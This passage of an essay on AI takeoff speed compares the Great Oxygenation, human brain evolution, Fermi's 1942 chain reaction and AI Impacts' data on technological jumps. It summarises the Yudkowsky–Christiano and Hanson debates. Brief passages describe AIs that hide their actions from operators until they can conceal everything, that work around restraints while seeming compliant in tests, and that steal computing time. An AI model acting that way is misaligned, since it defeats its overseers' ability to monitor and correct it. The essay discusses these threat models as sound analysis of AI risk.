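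Positive feedback may have helped. In 2006 Colin Goldblatt, Timothy Lenton and Andrew Watson argued that the atmosphere had two stable states, one with very little oxygen and one with much more. Once enough oxygen collects, sunlight turns some of it into ozone. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that drives reactions between oxygen and methane, so oxygen disappears more slowly and its level rises further.

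Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life that existed at the time. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, but the descendants of some survivors still live in airless mud and in the guts of animals. Other microbes evolved ways to use oxygen, and animals eventually came to depend on it. The change was slow enough for countless generations to adapt, but it still transformed the whole planet. A slow AI takeoff could also end with the former inhabitants surviving only in marginal habitats. The comparison is limited, though, because people who saw a slow change coming could, unlike microbes, decide to stop it.

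### One ape with a larger brain

The evolution of human intelligence is the closest natural precedent for the arrival of a new kind of mind. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. An adult chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, and an adult human's is about 1,350, more than three times as large. Fossil skulls show roughly when the human brain grew.

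| Years ago | Stage | Typical brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | *Australopithecus*, an upright ape | 450 |
| 2 million | Early *Homo* | 600–700 |
| 1 million | *Homo erectus* | 900–1,000 |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,300–1,400 |
| 11,500 | First farming | About the same |
| 250 | Start of industry | About the same |

The oldest known fossil of the genus *Homo* is about 2.8 million years old. If the time since then were a single day, *Homo sapiens* would appear shortly before 9:30 p.m., farming about six minutes before midnight, and industry in the last eight seconds.

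Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the genera of large land mammals died out. Researchers still disagree about how much human hunting and a changing climate each contributed. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where people settled around 1300, when the climate was fairly steady. Within about two centuries they had wiped out all nine species of moa, which were giant flightless birds. Africa lost a smaller share of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas, perhaps because animals there evolved alongside human ancestors whose hunting improved slowly. If so, the speed of the change mattered as well as its size. Moas, like Guam's birds, were suddenly exposed to a predator that was already capable.

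Human intelligence overturned the balance among large animals but left much of the living world in place. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans make up about 36% of the total weight of the world's mammals, livestock about 60%, and wild mammals, including whales, about 4%. Yet humans contain only about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, and bacteria outweigh them about a thousandfold.

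### The inference from apes to AI

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how little human brains seem to differ from chimpanzee brains. Both have the same main parts, as he and Soares point out on If Anyone Builds It, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and somewhat different wiring, but mostly they have more brain. Although the human brain grew gradually, an enormous gap in power opened up between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold effect, and that AI could probably cross one too.

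Yudkowsky develops the point in a written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to change the world more gradually, though still very fast by ordinary standards (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky argues that early humans needed brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same kind of brain could later learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that some fairly small addition to an ape's brain must have opened up many fields at once. He also denies that having most of the human brain's abilities brings a proportionate share of human achievements. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

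A threefold increase in size evidently isn't enough on its own to cross such a threshold, at least if an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, are anything like brain volume. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later, which would mean that size tripled more than six times. The models became far more useful, but none left its rivals behind as humans left chimpanzees behind. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and suggest that what's missing might be better long-term memory. But the more possibilities there are for what's missing, the less the human case helps anyone predict when AI will acquire it.

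The dates also fit the argument poorly. Human brains reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, but people lived as hunter-gatherers for nearly all the time since. Yudkowsky answers that the later gains came from new ways of thinking, which could spread much faster than genes because they needed no new brain. That is reasonable, but it means much of humanity's power came from what people learned after their brains had stopped growing.

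### Selection for something else

Christiano accepts that humans pulled away quickly but denies that AI must do the same. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on technology or science. Even the ability to pass on knowledge mainly helps the group, while evolution acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Progress was fast once circumstances changed and selection began to favour such abilities.

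Suppose a dog breeder selects only for coat colour for a century and then starts selecting for herding. The dogs may improve at herding very quickly, because all the easy gains are still available. A breeder who had selected for herding from the start would have made those gains long before. Christiano expects AI developers to be like the second breeder, because they aim for usefulness throughout.

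Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it goes from a reason why AI might differ from human evolution straight to the assumption that progress will be smooth. The human case still shows that a small change in design can bring very broad abilities, and developers might find such a change late. He adds that even steady progress can change behaviour abruptly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

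Christiano's argument also requires that people won't overlook what evolution overlooked. Ngo is only 30% confident that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*. He also notes that developers don't design most of an AI's abilities directly. They train it on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over to others, so they too may be selecting for something other than what they want. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* is that the optimiser's skill matters less than its target. Culture did little for the short-term fitness that evolution selects for, but it is useful, and developers want usefulness.

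Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange for abilities that developers can measure and customers will pay for, such as writing software. His reply is weaker for abilities that nobody sets out to improve. For example, a model might get better at concealing its actions from its operators as a by-product of getting better at planning.

### Was it the brain at all?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual humans are not especially impressive. Their advantage is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little. In one experiment he discusses, two-year-olds did about as well as adult chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning by watching others.

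He also describes cases in which people with normal brains lacked the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after living for weeks on nardoo, a fern that local people ate. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Local people prepared it in a way that made it safe, but Burke and Wills had copied only part of the recipe. In the far north of Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

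But copying has something like a threshold of its own. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong (1/(1 − 0.9) = 10). At 95% the average is about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A modest improvement in the brain could therefore have had a very large effect on culture by making copying more reliable. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland along these lines. Brains clearly matter too, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs but never anything close to a human language. Henrich's account therefore leaves room for a threshold in the brain, although crossing it brought little power until culture had accumulated for a very long time.

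Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who thinks people exaggerate the chance of one AI suddenly racing ahead, goes further in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) and concludes that the jump can't happen again. Humans went from no symbolic language to a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it, which Vinding calls zero-to-one steps. He argues that an AI could improve on human physics but couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some. He also thinks people could understand a superintelligence much better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory would apply to it too.

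Those particular steps can't happen twice, but there may be others. Unlike a human mind, software can copy itself exactly within minutes and could test changes to its own design. People can also understand an opponent without being able to resist it. Chess programmers, for example, understand in general terms how their programs choose moves but still lose to them.

Vinding uses chess to question the idea that all humans are clustered near the bottom of a very long scale of intelligence. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, an early beginner has about 300 points and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. By the estimates Vinding cites, perfect play would rate around 3,600, so the best human would be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But with a gap of about 700 points, the scale predicts that the best human would still score less than 2% of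 the available points against a perfect player.

Vinding is more persuasive about what intelligence can do without tools. *When Machines Improve Machines* describes new machines as products of a large system of existing tools in which human ingenuity is just one part. In another essay, he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. People could improve these machines sooner, but many machines already achieve 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double that only once or twice.

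An AI would inherit those tools along with the books. Early humans built up language, farming and science over thousands of generations, whereas a new AI model learns from the written results during training. This could mean that AI won't have a jump like the human one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the analogy with evolution, in which training would produce an inner process that improves far faster than the training itself.

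It could, however, add to that culture much faster than people do. Human knowledge grows slowly, in part because every child starts with none and needs twenty years or more to reach the frontier of a science. If one copy of an AI program made a discovery, its developers could give it to a million other copies the same day. Some delays would remain, since crops take a season to grow and power stations take years to build.

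## What does a nuclear chain reaction show about sudden change?

The growth of a self-reinforcing process depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes. Physicists can measure both for a nuclear chain reaction, but researchers can only roughly estimate them for brains, cultures and invading snakes. This makes the chain reaction the most exact example of runaway change that writers on AI use.

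### The multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in nuclei, hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the uranium, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause new fissions. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

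If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something lowers *k*. Physicists call a reaction critical when *k* is exactly 1. Suppose 1,000 atoms split at the start. After a thousand generations, a *k* of 0.99 leaves essentially no fissions, while a *k* of 1.01 gives about 21 million per generation.

There are signs of the threshold before a reaction reaches it. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and each can start a chain. Counting the first fission, a chain contains on average 1 + *k* + *k*² + … fissions, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1 the sum has no limit. So *k* can creep up in small, even steps while the size of the chains goes from modest to unbounded. (Chalmers's series of gains in intelligence, each half as large as the one before, behaves like a chain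 reaction with a *k* of 0.5.)

### Chicago, December 1942

In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a rackets court under the stands of a Chicago stadium. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The team could raise *k* by adding layers, because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger pile.

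Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report later declassified, describes how his team knew when the pile was nearing the critical point. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. Because such a curve is hard to extend by eye, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, which gave a number that would reach zero at the critical point. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, so he could predict that it would reach zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. During construction, strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held *k* below 1, and any one strip was enough to do this.

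On 2 December they took out all but one of the strips and then withdrew the last one in stages. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the neutron count rose and levelled off after each stage, and Fermi correctly predicted each level. Late in the morning a safety rod slammed in by itself because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon he had the strip pulled out another foot and said that this time the count would not level off. It kept climbing until 3:53 p.m., for either 17 or 28 minutes, depending on which of two recorded starting times is right.

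With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006. Fermi reports that the intensity doubled roughly every minute, and that the run ended at about half a watt, less than a small torch bulb uses, when the automatic safety rods went in. The reaction was fully runaway, but slow enough that the people in the room could do calculations on a slide rule while it happened.

### Why it took minutes

Fermi's pile could be controlled because a few neutrons are released late. Most, called prompt neutrons, leave the splitting nucleus almost at once. But the fragments of the nucleus are unstable, and some release another neutron seconds or even a minute later. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons are 0.65% of the total.

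That small share matters because the delay is so long. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which a prompt neutron takes 0.00005 seconds to produce the next generation and a delayed one takes 12.5 seconds. The average over all neutrons is 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times the prompt figure. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction takes over a thousand generations to double. That is about a minute and a half at the average generation time, but it would be about a twentieth of a second if every neutron were prompt.

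The average is only a good guide while the chain still needs the delayed neutrons. Once prompt neutrons alone can keep it going, it no longer has to wait for the late ones. A more exact rule uses four quantities:

- ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*, the reactivity, which measures how far *k* is above 1
- β, the share of neutrons that are delayed
- λ, the rate at which the unstable fragments decay
- Λ, the time between generations of prompt neutrons

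Let *T* be the time in which the reaction grows *e*-fold, or about 2.7 times. Engineers call this the reactor period. When ρ is positive but well below β,

*T* ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ)

and when ρ is well above β,

*T* ≈ Λ/(ρ − β).

These examples use β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 0.0001 seconds. If *k* is 1.001, ρ is 0.000999, and the first formula gives 0.005501/0.0000799, or about 69 seconds. If *k* is 1.010, ρ is 0.0099, and the second gives 0.0001/0.0034, or about 0.03 seconds. Neither formula works when ρ is close to β, where the full equation gives about half a second.

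| *k* | Time to grow 2.7-fold | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 (Fermi's pile) | 123 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 1.001 | 69 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 1.003 | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1.010 | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Raising *k* from 1.001 to 1.010, an increase of less than 1%, makes the reaction grow more than 2,000 times as fast. The reaction starts to grow at 1 and becomes too fast for anyone to control by hand at about 1.0065, a threshold physicists call prompt critical. A Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, notes that all reactors built until then had stayed below that threshold, and describes a chain reaction beyond it as explosive in character.

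The constants are fairly accurate. A mean delay of 12.5 seconds gives λ = 1/12.5 = 0.08. The value of Λ is at the slow end of the handbook's range, though neutrons in a graphite pile take even longer, close to a thousandth of a second. Using that figure would slow growth beyond prompt critical about tenfold but hardly matter for the first formula, which doesn't contain Λ. The biggest simplification is using a single λ. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from the same handbook, lists six groups of fragments with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. Solving the equation with all six gives about 55 seconds at a *k* of 1.001, compared with 69 from the simple rule. For Fermi's pile, the six-group solution gives a doubling time of about 75 seconds, reasonably close to his "every minute".

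The same page gives a delayed share of 0.0021 for plutonium-239. At a *k* of 1.003, the power of a uranium-235 reactor takes 15 seconds to grow 2.7-fold. In a plutonium reactor with the same prompt generation time, that growth would take about a tenth of a second, because the reactor would already be past prompt critical. Someone who knew *k* but not the fuel could be wrong about the speed by a factor of more than a hundred.

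### What ends a reaction

Every chain reaction eventually stops growing because its fuel runs out, heat changes how the material absorbs neutrons, or the material flies apart and the neutrons escape.

About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon went critical. Groundwater slowed the neutrons, as graphite did in Chicago. When the rock grew hot, the water boiled away, *k* fell below 1 and the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and water seeped back. Traces of xenon gas in the rock suggest that the reaction ran for about half an hour at a time, with pauses of about two and a half hours, and this cycle continued for hundreds of thousands of years. Oklo is a strong example of natural negative feedback for those who expect equilibrium.

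Engineers can build the same kind of limit into a reactor. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes research reactors called TRIGAs, which operators deliberately push past prompt critical in short pulses. Their special fuel becomes worse at sustaining the reaction as it heats up, so each pulse ends in a fraction of a second.

The Hiroshima bomb also reached a limit. It held about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram split before the explosion blew the core apart and stopped the reaction. By then the bomb had released enough energy to destroy the city. AI progress must probably also run out of chips, data or ideas eventually, but that doesn't tell us whether the limit would resemble Oklo's or Hiroshima's.

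### From uranium to AI

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chain reaction to answer people who are reassured by AI's steady progress. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from just below 1 to just above it. The reaction then grows instead of dying out, even though the neutrons are the same as before. The example shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but showing that AI has such a threshold requires separate evidence, such as their comparison of humans with chimpanzees.

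Yudkowsky had discussed Fermi's pile at more length in 2013, cautioning that "No argument by analogy is intended". He treats *k* as a return on investment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from applying its existing improvements to itself. His "fizzle" corresponds to a *k* below 1, and his "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, to a *k* slightly above 1. His explosion corresponds to a pile well past prompt critical. In that case, an AI could rewrite its own software or buy or steal time on more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

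In this analogy, which is useful for thinking about speed, the slow steps in AI development play the role of delayed neutrons. Two AIs with equal returns on each round of improvement would affect people very differently if one had to build a new factory for each round and the other could finish a round in an afternoon.

The comparison fails in one respect, which favours the sceptics. Prompt and delayed neutrons add together, so a pile with enough prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. In AI development, the fast steps may have to wait for the slow ones. If each new model needs a three-month training run, one set of computers can produce at most four a year, however quickly an AI writes the code. To get past that limit, an AI would have to shorten the runs or find large gains that don't need one, such as better ways of using an existing model.

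More basically, nobody can calculate *k* for AI. Physicists can count neutrons, which are all alike, but AI ability has no agreed unit, and a 10% gain on one test may mean a large gain or none on another. There is also no agreed theory of how much one gain should help to produce the next. Economists have tried to estimate something similar, the returns to research, but their estimates are far less precise than Fermi's.

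Fermi could not rely on theory alone. His team estimated *k* for each kind of uranium and graphite lattice from small test piles, and the finished pile showed those estimates were 0.003 or 0.004 too low. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile went critical at three-quarters of the height the most cautious estimates required.

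An error of 0.004 is more than half of the gap between critical and prompt critical. The original plan was a full sphere, and Fermi's figures allow a rough estimate of its *k*. Escaping neutrons lowered the finished pile's *k* by about 0.054, and this loss is inversely proportional to the square of the radius. If the extra layers had been as good as the rest, the full sphere would have had a *k* of about 1.008 with all its cadmium removed, which is past prompt critical. Guided by nightly foil measurements, the team stopped building long before that point.

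AI developers might hope for a similar warning. If AI fed back into its own improvement with a *k* of 0.9, every gain that human researchers made would end up ten times as large, and developers ought to notice. But they would have to separate the AI's contribution from the humans', and the feedback would have to rise gradually, as it did in Fermi's pile, where each of more than fifty layers added a little to *k*. A single discovery that took AI's *k* from 0.5 to 1.1 would give no such warning.

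Close to the threshold, it is also hard to tell whether growth will level off or run away. Fermi notes that when *k* is just under 1, the count takes a long time to level off. For a while it looks much like the slow growth of a pile with *k* just over 1, so a few minutes of rising counts can't distinguish the two without a calculation. A year or two of accelerating AI progress would be ambiguous for the same reason.

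Yudkowsky also points out that AI is harder to control than a pile because uranium bricks don't try to push a cadmium rod back out. An AI that pursued a goal might work around an obstacle, much as a company works around a shortage or a tax. Fermi could test his rods one at a time and trust the result, but if such an AI stayed within a restraint during a test, that would show only that it had so far failed or chosen not to get around it.

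*k* may also fall as the easy improvements run out. The economist Robin Hanson raised this possibility in 2008 in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson observes that people have often used tools to improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

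Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but the team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, which no small team can supply. Yudkowsky replies that the outcome depends on how quickly a team's output becomes an input to its own work, and that this explains why human brains took over while Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's mouse made his engineers' work easier but did not improve their brains, so the case is better evidence about AI as a tool for human researchers than about AI that does the research itself.

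### Bacteria in a dish and a pen on its tip

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then only hours to cover the dish. If the dish is full at noon, it is half full at eleven and less than a thousandth full at two in the morning. Unlike the pile, the bacteria cross no threshold. They grow at the same rate throughout, and the change seems sudden because the colony is too small to see for most of that time.

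In a real bacterial colony, cells in the middle soon run short of food, so most growth happens at the edge, which spreads outwards at a fairly steady speed. The dish still fills, but more slowly than constant doubling would predict. Anyone who extends an early growth curve, for bacteria or for AI, has to ask when crowding or a similar limit will begin to slow growth.

Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip. The pen falls whichever way it leans, whereas a pile is stable at a *k* of 0.99. As with the pile, the image leaves out what determines the speed of the change, which for a pen is its length. The lean of a 15-centimetre pen grows 2.7-fold in about a tenth of a second, while that of a 1.5-metre pole takes about a third of a second. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react, so with practice they can balance the pole on a palm but not the pen. Comparing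 AI to a pen therefore assumes that the change would be too fast to correct, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

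## How often does technology jump, and has AI jumped?

Nobody can calculate *k* for AI, so some researchers have instead counted how often earlier technologies improved abruptly. If such jumps have been common, a jump in AI would need no special explanation, but if they have been rare, people who predict one have to explain why AI would be an exception.

The most thorough count comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. From 2015 its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and found usable records for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results. (Some of her statistics cover 38 trends.)

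### Turning a jump into years

Nobody can compare metres of height directly with degrees of temperature. AI Impacts therefore converts each improvement into the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracts the years it really took:

jump = (new record − last record) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the simplest case. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by about 0.41 degrees a year from 1911 to 1986, when it reached 35 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvins. That gain of 58 degrees would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, which put it about 140 years ahead of the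 trend.

Many trends grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. For those, the size of a jump in years is ln(new/last) divided by the yearly growth rate *g*. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, had roughly half the power of TNT by weight. The best chemical explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times the power of TNT, so *g* was about 0.00115, or 0.115% a year. The nuclear bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT for its weight. The jump was therefore ln(4,500/1.85)/0.00115, or about 6,800 years of growth at the earlier rate.

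If explosives had instead followed a straight line, the same bomb would have been 3.8 million years early. The researchers chose the shape of each trend by eye and favoured percentage growth when unsure, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The number of years is therefore only a rough guide to how surprising a jump was, especially when the number runs into the thousands.

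AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, since a departure from a trend based on a few scattered data points isn't surprising. Ten events met both criteria.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
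| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
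| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | 6,800 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 caused jumps of at least ten years in trends too short or noisy to be sure. Grace expects further checking to change the list of robust jumps by at most three entries.

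### Why they happened and what they changed

People who expect an AI jump mention the nuclear bomb more than any other case. A chain reaction has a threshold, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the jump to the fact that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Physicists found a new source of energy, and there was no source of intermediate strength between it and the old one.

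However, AI Impacts finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from the first nuclear bombs. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 using TNT, about $5,600 using ammonium nitrate, and about $16,800 using the nuclear bombs of 1946, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices leave out casings and fuses.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smooth on the measures people care about most, because they look hardest for improvements there and find the small ones early. That may be true of cost in general, but in 1945 the weight of a bomb mattered more than its price. The balance between attack and defence broke because a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which had previously taken hundreds.

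The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason with the first non-stop flight. The fastest liner of 1909 averaged 26 knots, and liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber at 106 knots. The gain of 80 knots was equal to about 361 years of progress at the liners' rate. Subtracting the ten years it actually took gives the 351 years in the table.

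The record jumped because aircraft gained enough range to cross the ocean, not because they suddenly became faster. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine already flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of that 1909 liner, and later aircraft were faster still. But their speeds didn't count until an aircraft could fly the 1,600 miles or so across, so sixteen years of progress in speed appeared in the record all at once.

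Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must be moving very fast when its engines stop. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' earlier records reached 288 knots. Any missile that could cross the ocean would therefore break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted this.

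AI could produce the same kind of jump. Suppose bookkeeping software gets faster and cheaper every year, but companies won't let it work alone until it makes fewer mistakes than a clerk. Once it does, they get all the earlier improvements in speed and price at once. The change would be sudden for bookkeepers, although an engineer who had tracked the error rate could have given them some warning.

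The *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, could build it with existing science, an iron hull and willing investors. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 its owners had expected, and they eventually sold it for laying telegraph cables. It remained the longest ship ever built for about forty years.

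The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump also depends on the assumed curve. Royal Navy warships had grown by an average of about 0.43% a year since 1637, and at that rate the ship was 416 years ahead. But naval growth was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* plots 1 divided by the cube of each record tonnage and gets a nearly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. This means tonnage was growing hyperbolically and would become infinite at that date. On that curve, a ship of any size was due by about 1869, so one launched in 1858 was at most about eleven years early. Fermi used a similar method to predict correctly when his nuclear pile would go critical, but ships did not stay on their curve. The Navy's record tonnage rose by only about a third between 1863 and 1876.

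Other record-breaking technologies also changed little. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles high, but it was only accurate enough to hit a city, and the German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph failed after about a month. While it worked, it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Some inventions changed a great deal without causing robust jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a drug effective enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet". The printing press caused no robust jump in the number of books, but afterwards output doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

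A jump in a trend is therefore weak evidence that a balance broke. The nuclear bomb mattered because it overwhelmed existing defences, whereas the *Great Eastern* offered capacity that hardly anyone needed.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it examined. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress.

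Those figures are too high to apply to technology in general, since people had suggested many of the trends because they seemed to jump. AI Impacts (2015) describes its results as at most a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged two large jumps each, while six came closer to tracking how well a product did its main job and had no large jumps. AI's general ability is more like the second kind of measure, so this counts somewhat in favour of smooth progress, though six trends aren't many.

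In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that only a third of these would pass a check as strict as AI Impacts', which leaves 4 in 50. He rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump.

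A commenter from AI Impacts could partly check that guess, because the group had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three. At that rate, about five of his 12 would be confirmed as jumps, close to the four he assumed. Seven cases is a small sample, and the commenter notes that broad categories such as robotics have more chances to contain a jump.

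For AI, Sempere raises his estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, with a 2% chance each year if it is going to have one. Together, these give about a 5% chance over ten years. He says that he reached the higher figures by judgment rather than by a method, and that they might not apply once AI does the research.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of cases. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* compares the *Great Eastern* with other ships by length instead of tonnage and finds a jump of about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. Readers of his later post had a similar argument about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model of a few months earlier, but its skill at predicting text, the task it was trained for, improved about as much as expected from earlier models.

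Another reader thought the exercise nearly useless for judging the risk from AI. Given enough archives and hindsight, he argued, a historian can make almost anything look continuous. He asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their vessels over generations, but the Aztecs first saw the results in 1519. This objection is strong if AI Impacts' results are supposed to show how much warning people will get. It is weaker if the results are used only to estimate how often people who follow a technology closely are surprised.

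Grace also noticed that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

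Paul Christiano, who expects more gradual change than Yudkowsky does, has an argument for why jumps should be rare where the stakes are high. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), it runs roughly like this:

1. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI.
2. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. The worse version may be slower, dearer or less reliable.
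3. If many people want something, and a slightly worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make the worse version first.

Therefore a slightly less powerful AI will already have changed the world before any extremely powerful one arrives.

By gradual change Christiano means that world output will double within four years at some point before it first doubles within one.

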